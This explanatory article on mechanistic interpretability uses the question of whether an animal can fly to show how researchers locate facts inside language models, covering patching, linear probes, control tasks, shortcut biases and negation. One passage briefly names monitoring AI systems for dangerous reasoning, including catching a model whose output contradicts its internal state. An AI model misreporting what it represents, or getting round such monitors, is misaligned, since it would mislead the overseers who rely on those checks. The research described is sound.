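# Simple attribute questions, such as whether an animal can fly, as tests of where language models store information

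## The animal question and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "Question: can an eagle fly? Answer:", a competent model continues with "yes". If the prompt asks about a penguin instead, it continues with "no". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, use such simple questions to find out where in the model the answer comes from.

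Each question names a subject (the animal) and asks about one of its attributes (whether it can fly). Researchers insert different animals into a fixed sentence, called the template. They keep it simple so that changing the animal can flip a one-word answer. They can then run the model on an eagle and on a penguin and compare its internal states position by position. A localization is a claim that particular positions, layers, components or weights hold or carry the information behind the answer.

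### From the prompt to "yes"

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word of the eagle prompt stays whole, the prompt has nine tokens: "Question", a colon, "can", "an", "eagle", "fly", a question mark, "Answer" and a second colon. A rarer animal's name may take up several tokens, and the final token of the name is the last subject position. The second colon is the answer position, because the model predicts the next token from the vector it builds there.

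Every token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more by Jurafsky and Martin's count. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a "residual stream", to which every layer adds its output. They compare it to a communication channel: the stream computes nothing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Write h(i, l) for the residual stream at position i after layer l. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, each layer then does the following:

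h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + A(i, l) + M(i, l)

Here A(i, l) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and M(i, l) is the output of its MLP, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to a later one. At the answer position, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector from every position so far, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and mixes the positions' "value" vectors in those proportions. If "eagle" receives a share of 0.8, most of what the head writes at the answer position comes from the eagle's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the positions a head reads from are separable from the information it moves. A head could therefore read from the animal's position on every prompt, copying flight for the eagle and no flight for the penguin, without storing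 anything about either bird.

An MLP layer transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over its neurons:

M = g(x·k₁)v₁ + g(x·k₂)v₂ + …

The vector x is the layer's input, k is the pattern a neuron responds to, v is the vector the neuron contributes, and g determines how strongly it contributes v based on how well x matches k. An MLP layer can therefore be read as a kind of lookup table. For example, a neuron whose k matches "eagle" could have a v that represents flight.

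After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the answer position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 3, "yes" is about twenty times as probable as "no". The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added at that position, so Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into one contribution per head and per MLP layer.

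The split is easy to misread because it credits a component only for what it writes at the answer position. If an MLP layer adds the flight information at the "eagle" position and an attention head later copies it to the answer position, the split credits only the head.

### Tokens read only what came before

Each position in a transformer of this kind can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", the model has no access to the words that follow, which could be "was too tired", making "it" the chicken, or "was too wide", making "it" the road.

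The eagle prompt has the same structure. At the "eagle" position, the model has processed only "Question: can an eagle", so every vector there would be the same if the question were whether an eagle can swim. If an experimenter finds flight information at that position, the word "fly" therefore did not trigger it. The model added it when it processed "eagle", perhaps along with much other information about eagles. This argument does not hold if the attribute comes first, as in "On the subject of flying: can an eagle do it?"

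The rule also limits which positions an intervention can affect. When a researcher changes the vector at "eagle", the change can affect "fly", the question mark and the answer position, but not "can" or "an".

Some recent designs keep this order but drop the separate links between positions. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the two models in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), has blocks that combine all past tokens into a single state. An experimenter can still change a vector in such a model, but those blocks have no separate connection from "eagle" to the answer position to cut.

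### Three meanings of "stored"

The question "Where does the model store the fact that eagles fly?" can be about weights, activations or the components that move information. The literature switches between these meanings, though some papers are careful. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), for example, distinguishes the question of where a model stores facts from its own question of how the model retrieves them while processing a prompt.

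Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every prompt. The k and v vectors in the formula above are weights. If a particular v encodes flight for eagles, it does so while the model is translating a recipe. The most direct test changes the weights and leaves the prompt alone. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, trained a model called OLMo-7B on invented facts of the type "John Doe lives in Tokyo". To score a component C, they consider putting only its newly trained weights into the original model and measuring how much the right answer gains:

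score of C = R(with the new weights of C) − R(with all the old weights)

R measures how well the model answers, and in practice Feng and colleagues approximate the difference with gradients. An animal version would teach the model that the velk, a made-up creature, can fly, and then look for the components whose weight changes encode that fact. Feng and colleagues found that the model learned such facts at two sites, an early one and a late one, which supported different kinds of further inference. However, the model had only just learned those facts, through brief extra training. Eagles appear in many texts throughout a model's training, and knowledge about them may be spread quite differently.

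An activation is a vector that the model computes while reading a particular prompt, such as the residual stream at "eagle". That vector may encode the ability to fly in a form that a probe, a small classifier trained on such vectors, can detect. A different prompt will produce a different vector. Activations can also carry a fact that no weight encodes. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned velks can correctly answer the prompt "A velk is an animal that can fly. Question: can a velk fly? Answer:". The information must be somewhere in the model's activations, but it came from the prompt.

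*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* describes an experiment in which the prompt gave a dog's name, Pepper in one run and Rocky in another. The experiment used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another, and measured how much of the difference between the two answers this restored. Patching the question's subject, "dog", restored 0.00 of the difference at every depth, while patching the position of the name restored 1.00 up to the late layers. Because the prompt supplied the name, it would be absurd to conclude that the model's weights store "Pepper" at that position. The same inference seems more plausible for a fact about eagles, but the patch alone supports it no better.

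An attention head may move information from the animal's position to the answer position. Switching it off may make the model fail on eagles, sparrows and penguins alike, even though every weight that encodes a fact about birds is untouched. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to activation experiments in general. A component may look critical because it gathers or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, while its own weights encode nothing of the ability being tested. They instead transplant weights from a specialised model into its base model. For instruction following, they found candidate sources in shallow layers and routing heads in later ones. Their results don't show whether animal facts follow the same pattern, but the objection applies to experiments on animal facts too.

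A neuron that identifies an animal can also be mistaken for one that stores facts about it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond consistently to varied prompts about one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a cell stopped the model from recalling facts about its entity but did not affect recall about other entities. If a model had an eagle cell, the cell might store the fact that eagles fly, or it might only register that the text is about an eagle, with later layers supplying flight, diet and plumage. Suppressing the cell would remove the answer in both cases.

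### Why the location matters

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's practical goals, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations and extracting knowledge from them. Facts about animals are a modest place to begin, but anyone can check the answers.

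A localization that serves one purpose well may be of little use for another. Monitoring a model as it runs requires activations. A monitor might detect that the internal state marks penguins as flightless even though the model outputs that they can fly. Correcting a false belief permanently, by changing a few weights without affecting the rest of the model, requires a place in the weights where the change will last. Explaining why the model answered "yes" requires the weights, the activations and the route between them.

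### A family of questions, and two inferences

The animal question is one of many in which a prompt names a subject and the model has to supply one of its attributes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how models recall which sport an athlete plays. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Other researchers ask models which city a landmark is in.

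Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) use the flight question in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. Their test set, which is not a standard benchmark, has about 200 items that they generated with a language model and checked by hand. Each prompt gives an instruction ("Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly") and then the animal. A companion task asks for the animal's typical colour. They located the model's representation of the task by copying states from the end of the instruction into a run without an instruction. Their experiment does not show where the model stores facts about the animals, such as whether an eagle can fly.

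Research on these questions relies partly on inferring where a model stores information from the effects of experiments. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". But the patched site may carry the information and be outweighed by other sites that still hold the original subject's information. This is plausible because, in two models of about eight billion weights, Hochman and colleagues found that most of the facts they explored had at least one alternative set of layers sufficient to retrieve them.

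A positive effect also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which prompts are compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from an Italian version of the sentence help locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while activations from a sentence about the Louvre help locate where it represents the landmark. An eagle and a penguin differ in colour, habitat and diet as well as flight, so patching activations from one to the other transfers all of these differences together.

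Specialists disagree about what the accumulated effects show. The literature review in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats studies of probing and editing as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts. Hochman and colleagues conclude that storage and retrieval are far from well understood, and suggest that an edit can succeed at any stage the computation has to pass through. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which traces the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods in the small model GPT-2, also accepts that one can edit a fact somewhere the network does not store it. Two athletes are too few to settle much about facts in general, but one clear case of a successful edit away from the storage site would be enough to show that a successful edit does not establish where a fact is stored.

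The other inference is from a short template to realistic prompts. The eagle prompt has nine tokens, one animal and no competing information. Someone using a model might instead write a paragraph about an injured eagle, mention an ostrich in the next enclosure, and ask in passing whether "it" could reach the ledge. The activations differ between these prompts, and the components that matter may differ too, although the shared weights make the inference attractive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that they kept instruction and query apart on purpose, and that real instructions often mix the two. In the template, an attention head has only one animal to draw on. In the paragraph, the same head could draw on either the eagle or the ostrich, and an experiment on the template can't determine which.

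## Choosing the animals, the attribute and the wording

Before looking inside the model, a researcher has to list the animals, decide which of them can fly and word the question. A careless choice at any of these steps can let the model answer correctly through a shortcut that does not use the stored fact. If the model takes the shortcut, a localization experiment will locate the shortcut instead of the fact, and the results may look just as clear.

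### Listing and labelling the animals

In an invented list of 100 animals, 40 are birds, of which 34 can fly and six cannot. Of the other 60, six can fly (bats and insects) and 54 cannot.

Some animals are hard to label as able or unable to fly. Chickens flutter over fences, flying squirrels glide, and young queen ants have wings while worker ants do not. Researchers can drop such animals or adopt a rule, for example that only sustained flapping counts. Either is fine as long as they decide before collecting the model's answers.

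Even a clear label describes a kind of animal, not every member of it. *Know your exceptions* (2024) treats "Birds fly" as a generic, a sentence that reports a regularity and tolerates exceptions such as penguins, ostriches and emus. "An eagle can fly" is similar, since an eagle with a broken wing does not make it false. But a question about birds in general is a different test from a question about eagles. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), models judge whether "Birds fly" is true before and after reading that penguins don't fly. A model could do this well without having stored anything about eagles.

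Some names suggest an answer. "Flying fox" contains the right one, and "flying squirrel" contains the wrong one if gliding doesn't count. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) raises this problem for factual queries in general, such as "Federico López was born in", where the name suggests a Spanish-speaking country whether or not the model has stored anything about him. Names can also share a word. If the six flightless birds included the emperor, king and gentoo penguins, a model could get all three right by linking the word "penguin" with not flying. The list would then have fewer independent exceptions than it appears to.

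### The class shortcut

| | Can fly | Cannot fly |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 34 | 6 |
| Other animals | 6 | 54 |

A model that had learned nothing about individual species could still apply the rule "birds fly, others do not". It would be right about 34 birds and 54 other animals, which is 88% of the list. Only the 12 exceptions test whether a model knows which animals can fly, rather than just which are birds. A model that scores 90% may have learned the rule and only two of the exceptions.

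Shortcuts like this are easy to build by accident. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that supports logical inference, and used several other tasks as controls. In one control, the model read statements about made-up categories ("All cumps are plints") and had to decide whether a named individual belonged to a given category. In an early version, whenever the right answer was "false", the question named a category that appeared nowhere in the statements. Checking whether the word had appeared therefore solved all 800 items. Qwen3-8B scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 on its replacement.

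The researcher can remove the class shortcut by taking six animals from each cell of the table. The class rule then scores 50% on those 24 animals. The sample is small, though, so a model that guessed at random would still get nine or more of the 12 exceptions right about 7% of the time. Keeping all 100 animals and reporting the four cells separately also exposes the shortcut, but the two cells of exceptions still have only six animals each.

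The same concern applies when a researcher chooses pairs of animals and compares the model's internal states for them. An eagle and a dog differ in whether they can fly, but also in everything else that separates birds from mammals. An eagle and a penguin are a better pair because both are birds, so there are fewer other differences between them.

### How much a yes or no can reveal

A yes/no attribute carries little information. The standard measure is entropy. If a share p of the animals can fly, the answer for one animal carries on average

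H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

The entropy of the answer is highest, at one bit, when half the animals fly. It is 0.88 bits with a 70/30 split and 0.97 bits with the 40/60 split of the invented list. Once the animal's class is known, 0.53 bits remain on average, so the class provides nearly half of the information in the answer.

Attributes with more possible values carry more information. Three equally common sports give 1.58 bits per athlete, and 100 countries with 100 different capitals give 6.64 bits per country. In practice, having more values matters because it reduces lucky guesses. Researchers often keep only the subjects for which the model answers correctly, as Google DeepMind's team did with its athletes. The team points out that if the model guessed at random among three sports for 1,000 athletes it had never learned about, about 333 would pass this filter. With a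 yes/no question, about 500 would pass, and with 100 capitals, about ten.

To reduce this effect, the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. That threshold is a weak filter for a yes/no question. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "yes" and "no", one of them will almost always exceed 50%, even when the model lacks the relevant information. A stricter threshold would help, as would asking about each animal in several wordings.

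Yes/no questions have advantages too. The answers are single common words, so the difference between their logits measures the model's preference between them for every animal. Each answer also has many examples. Capitals don't, because each belongs to one country, so a researcher who trains a probe on them has no other examples of the same answer to test it on. Sports are a compromise between the two, and the team at Google DeepMind liked them partly because each answer has many examples.

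### The template and its tokens

The template "Question: can an eagle fly? Answer:" needs "an" before "eagle" but "a" before "penguin", so the two prompts differ before the animal's name appears. Using plurals ("can eagles fly?") or only animals that take the same article avoids this problem.

Names also differ in length. If one animal's name takes one token and another's takes three, every later word sits at a different position in the two prompts, so a position-by-position comparison no longer matches the same words. The researcher can pad the shorter prompts with filler tokens that the attention heads cannot attend to. When a reader asked about such a token in one of Google DeepMind's diagrams, a team member guessed that they had padded the athletes' names for this reason and added that they could have kept only the two-token names. With animals, filtering by length could remove the exceptions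 first, because obscure flightless birds such as the takahe and the kakapo probably take more tokens than the duck and the eagle.

Adding a worked example before the question often helps a model do the task. For athletes, the team used an example about golf, which didn't favour any of the three sports the model had to choose between. A yes/no question can't have a neutral example like this, because the example's answer must also be "yes" or "no". The researcher can include one example with each answer and swap their order in half the prompts.

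### Answer words and balance

The words "yes" and "no" can themselves bias a model's answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first with two named options ("Valid" or "Void") and then as yes/no questions ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the change raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Braun also asked whether the models disagreed, so that "no" stood for the first option instead of the second. Four of the five still said "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral version, which Braun reads as a preference for the word itself. However, all five said "no" less often than they had picked the first option, so this evidence is mixed. German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and Braun tried only one wording per condition, so the size of the effect may not carry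 over to questions about animals.

The direction of the bias may not carry over either. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Some models favoured "yes" and others "no". To expose this, they calculate a "competence floor":

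floor = the lower of (accuracy where "yes" is right) and (accuracy where "no" is right)

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B scored a mediocre 54.8% overall, but its floor was 0.095 because it answered "yes" to almost everything. Only nine of the 29 models had floors above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Their inferences are also harder than asking whether an eagle can fly, so simple attribute questions should leave less room for a default answer.

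On the invented list, a model that always answers "no" scores 60% but has a floor of 0. The class rule is right about 85% of the animals that fly and 90% of those that don't, so its floor is 85%. A model can therefore still score well from class alone when "yes" and "no" are balanced. Using the lowest accuracy among the four cells of the table prevents this, because the class rule scores 0 on both kinds of exception.

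The answer words can also directly mislead researchers about what they have localized. Kean and Boix-Adsera had their models answer "1" for a valid argument and "2" for an invalid one. In the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, they removed the two directions in the activations that sufficed for the logic task. Accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell to 0% when the options were labeled 1 and 2, but was unaffected when the same options were labeled A and B. So at that depth, the two directions seem to have carried the choice between the digits rather than anything specific to logic.

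If the correct answer is "yes" for every animal that can fly, a state near the end of the model may encode only that the next word is "yes", not that the animal can fly. Wording half the prompts like "Is it false that an eagle can fly?" would help, because the same fact would then require the answer "no".

### Checking the intact model

An intervention can show which parts a model needs for a task only if the intact model can do the task. In one of Kean and Boix-Adsera's controls, the model has to identify the missing cell in a three-by-three grid of digit patterns. Qwen3-8B scored 0.540 without intervention, against a chance level of 0.500, so they declined to interpret its later scores on that task in either direction. Gemma-4-12B scored 0.692, which left room for an intervention to lower its score.

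The arithmetic supports their caution. They measure how much of a model's ability survives when they keep only part of its activations:

share kept = (accuracy after the intervention − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

For Qwen on the grids, the denominator is 0.04, so a change of two percentage points, which could easily be noise, would move the result by half the scale.

The baseline for the animal list should be the class rule's score of 0.88, since 0.5 is too low. A model that scores 0.90 beats the rule by only 0.02. Keeping only the animals the model gets right can raise the baseline further. If the model is right about all 88 animals that follow the rule and four of the 12 exceptions, the filtered list has 92 animals and the class rule scores 0.96 on it.

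### Negated questions

If a model continues "Birds can" with "fly", it may have stored a fact about what birds can do, or it may only have learned that "birds" and "fly" often occur together. Negating the prompt is one way to check. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) compared "Birds can" with "Birds cannot" in BERT, an early language model that fills in a missing word. BERT-large ranked "fly" first for both and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". They concluded that such models mostly relied on which words occur together and ignored the negation.

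They also trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of those it had to infer. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it classified all the unseen sentences correctly. Their results therefore show that one kind of training failed, not that this type of model can't learn negation.

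Models newer than BERT still have trouble with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation and tested six open-weight models on them, including Llama-3.1-8B. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. One reported failure is "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

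However, Zhou and colleagues also found that adding the negation shifted the models' preference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, though often by too little to change the answer. When they blocked attention heads in the later layers from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the layer at which to start blocking for each model after seeing which worked best. Still, a wrong answer to a negated question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the model may have processed the negation and then overridden it.

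Newer commercial models also fail, at least on unusual questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is correct. On questions they had answered correctly without the negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. People rarely ask such questions, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake, so these rates probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary negation.

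In none of these experiments did researchers ask whether a penguin can fly and then negate the question. The obvious negation, "Can't a penguin fly?", is a poor choice because it may be a request for agreement, and it is unclear what "no" would mean. "Is it false that a penguin can fly?" is clumsy but has only one right answer. When Hasan and colleagues compared similar wordings, the models they tested averaged 52.3% on questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Some of that fall may come from models interpreting the ambiguous version differently from the scoring key.

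### Memorization with rules of thumb

How much a researcher can hope to find also depends on what kind of fact an animal's ability to fly is. Google DeepMind's team define pure memorization as a task in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. In their example, learning that LeBron James plays basketball for the Lakers doesn't reveal which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In "memorization with rules of thumb", earlier examples help somewhat, but a perfect score still requires memorizing exceptions. For example, adding "s" usually forms an English plural, but "children" has to be learned separately.

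Flight belongs with the plurals by the team's definition, although they do not discuss it. The rule "birds fly" gives the right answer for most of the list, but a model has to learn the penguin and the bat as exceptions. Some exceptions follow smaller rules, since a model could group the ostrich, the emu and the rhea as large running birds. Flight also correlates with other attributes, such as having wings, and the team note that a network can store correlated facts more efficiently together than separately.

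The distinction matters because the team argue that pure memorization leaves little to interpret. If no general feature helps with the answer, then a neuron involved in looking it up can only be described by listing its responses to individuals, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. That list is exact but explains nothing further. Where rules of thumb exist, it makes sense to look for states that represent general features, which in the animal task might include "is a bird" or "has wings". The team would expect the model to handle exceptions to these rules at least partly by pure lookup.

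The animals that are easiest to explain don't show whether the model has stored anything about flight, because class alone gives the answer. The 12 animals that do show this may be stored in a way that has no readable structure. Even athletes' sports, which the team chose as a case close to pure memorization, can be partly guessed by rule of thumb, because the last token of a name gives some indication of the sport.

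### One narrow task

The test consists of a single question asked about a hundred animals. Google DeepMind's team defend this narrow focus by arguing that it is often useful to understand one narrow instance of a phenomenon deeply before trying to be general. They conjecture that models recall other kinds of facts by similar mechanisms, but did not investigate this. A narrow task also lets the researcher keep the wording, length and answer format constant, which is hard with questions collected from real users.

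Critics of narrow tasks object that the exact task may have barely shaped the model. Its training text contains many descriptions of eagles flying, but probably few lines that read "Question: can an eagle fly? Answer:". Large models also seem to use the same neurons for many features, which is called superposition. A neuron that appears to signal only flight on 100 short prompts may respond to different things in other text, and other mechanisms may become active when the prompts vary. Some critics would rather study a small network trained on the narrow task, because they could then examine it on everything it was trained to do.

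Nobody knows how closely the small network resembles a large one. A network trained only on 100 animals and their labels wouldn't need to represent an eagle's diet or habitat, so it couldn't show how a language model picks out flight from everything else it has learned about eagles, which is much of the purpose of the animal question. The objection applies more to the conclusions that researchers draw from a narrow task than to the choice to study one.

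## Reading the attribute from internal states

A model that answers "yes" for the eagle and "no" for the penguin must have activations that differ between the two prompts. Researchers can look for this difference with a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute to train and leaves the model unchanged.

### Fitting a linear probe

The researcher picks one layer and one position, for example layer 15 at the last subject position, runs the model on every prompt and saves the residual stream vector h from that place. The invented list gives 100 vectors, each with a label of 1 (can fly) or 0 (cannot). A linear probe converts a vector into a probability:

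p(fly) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p is high for the animals that fly and low for the others. If w·h + b is 2 for the eagle, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that it can fly. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far each animal's h lies along that direction.

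In a large model h has thousands of numbers, so the probe has many more weights than there are animals. As long as the 100 vectors are linearly independent, for any set of labels, even one chosen by coin toss, some w fits them perfectly. A perfect score on the animals used for fitting is therefore uninformative, and the researcher has to test the probe on animals it has not seen. A common method is to divide the list into five groups of 20, fit on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. All prompts about the same animal have to stay in the same group. If the training prompts include "can an eagle fly?" and the test prompts include "is an eagle able to fly?", the probe can succeed just by recognising the eagle.

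The class shortcut is a problem here too, so the researcher should report the probe's score on the 12 exceptions separately. A low score on them is ambiguous, because a linear probe can detect flight ability only if the model represents it in roughly the same direction for many animals. If the activations mark the penguin as flightless in a way that no other animal shares, a probe fitted on the other animals will miss it.

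### A map of layers and positions

Training a separate probe for each layer and token position produces a map of accuracies. This takes 288 probes for a 32-layer model and the nine-token eagle prompt.

A probe on "Question", the first colon or "can" cannot beat the 60% accuracy of always answering "cannot fly", because these tokens come before the animal's name. A higher score there points to a mistake in the experiment. A probe on the article may score higher, since "an" rules out the penguin. Any position from the animal's name onwards could contain the attribute.

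When a linear probe's accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the attribute has become easier to read with a weighted sum, but it may have been present earlier in a form the probe can't read. High accuracy across twenty layers may come from a single addition to the residual stream at the start, which the later layers left in place.

The highest score on the map should also be treated with caution. With 100 animals, each accuracy has a sampling error of about five percentage points. If the 288 scores were independent and none of the probes had found anything, the best score would exceed its true value by about 14 points by chance. Neighbouring cells have similar vectors, so the real inflation is smaller, but a researcher who picks the best cell should confirm its score on new animals.

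### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe has simply memorised. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English determines these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then compared the two accuracies:

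selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs, did not do so reliably.

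Accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0 on the first. They suggest the first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself. On the animal map, a high score in an early layer at "eagle" could have the same explanation.

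To use this control for flight, the researcher would fit the probe on some wordings of the question and test it on others, with the same animals in both. If the test animals are new, no probe can predict their random labels, and selectivity only measures how far the real accuracy is above chance. The control also doesn't detect the class shortcut. A probe that detected only whether the animal is a bird would score 88% on the real labels and about 60% on random ones. Its selectivity would be 28 points, even though it had no information about individual species.

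*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. A word such as "fly" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. This objection is weaker for the animal question, because the real label also depends only on the animal.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its proposed method was the least selective of those compared under the random-label control, but the most selective under the paper's other tests. A model's vectors may make words so easy to tell apart that even a simple probe can memorise their labels. A high control score therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors, so selectivity is better treated as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of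 how much the model knows.

### Information the model does not use

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose two of the numbers in h are +1 for animals that fly and −1 for the others, and later layers compute the answer from only one of them. A probe fitted to the unused number would be right every time, but changing that number from +1 to −1 for the eagle would leave the model's answer at "yes".

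Bogdan and Lindsey found a real case of this in *Slot Machines* (2026). They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight fictional characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They tried to read the traits from Qwen3-32B's activations in layer 45 of 64, at the full stop of every sentence.

Their probe had to predict the trait of every character introduced so far. They suspected that the model represents "this character is patient" differently from "the previous character was patient", so they gave the probe several linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a router that weights them:

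prediction = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + …)

Each W is one classifier, and the router sets the α's from h separately for each character. With one slot, accuracy averaged 29.7% over all characters and positions. Guessing among 15 equally common traits would give about 7%. Average accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four.

The probe was almost perfect for the character being described and also strong for the one just before. It was much weaker for characters further back, except for the first in the list. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Separate ordinary probes for every position and character produced a similar map of accuracies, so the pattern does not depend on the probe's unusual design. If Alice comes just before Bob, Bob's tokens therefore carry a second copy of Alice's trait.

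Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses this copy by patching activations in shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In one experiment, the model had to report whether anyone in the list was tall. The original list called Alice funny, and the researchers patched in activations from a list that called her tall. Patching Alice's own tokens shifted the model towards "yes". Patching Bob's tokens, which carried the copy, had "virtually zero impact", even though one tall character anywhere should have been enough for a "yes". When the model had to name the tall character, patching the characters' own tokens again changed the answer, and patching the tokens of the characters after them did not.

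The model uses the second copy for some questions but not others. When the question was who came after Alice, patching the tokens of the characters that followed shifted the answer. In another experiment, the model had to say whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at "Bob is cool" made it more likely to report a conflict, but only when the direction was added to the inputs of the MLP layers.

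Two things limit what this implies for the eagle. The probing experiment used long descriptions and the patching experiment used short lists, although the conflict experiment suggests that the short lists also produce a copy of the trait. More importantly, the prompt supplied the traits, whereas the eagle's ability to fly has to come from the weights. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the inference that if a probe can read a trait at some position, the model uses that position to answer. In the eagle prompt, a probe might read flight at the question mark while the answer position takes it from "eagle".

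Other models may use such copies differently. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which seem to require a model to attach two people to one word. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at recalling who did what, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. The researchers could not examine the internal states of Claude or Gemini, so it is unknown how they succeeded.

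### Describing activations in words

A linear probe can detect only the attribute it was trained on. Several newer methods instead pass the activation to a second language model, a verbalizer, which describes it in words. The simplest, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a new prompt and has a copy of the model, with no additional training, continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

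Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their oracle receives a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in ordinary English. For the eagle, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? Can this animal fly?", where the first question mark is the placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

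h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have comparable influence. The oracle is trained to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the position the activation came from.

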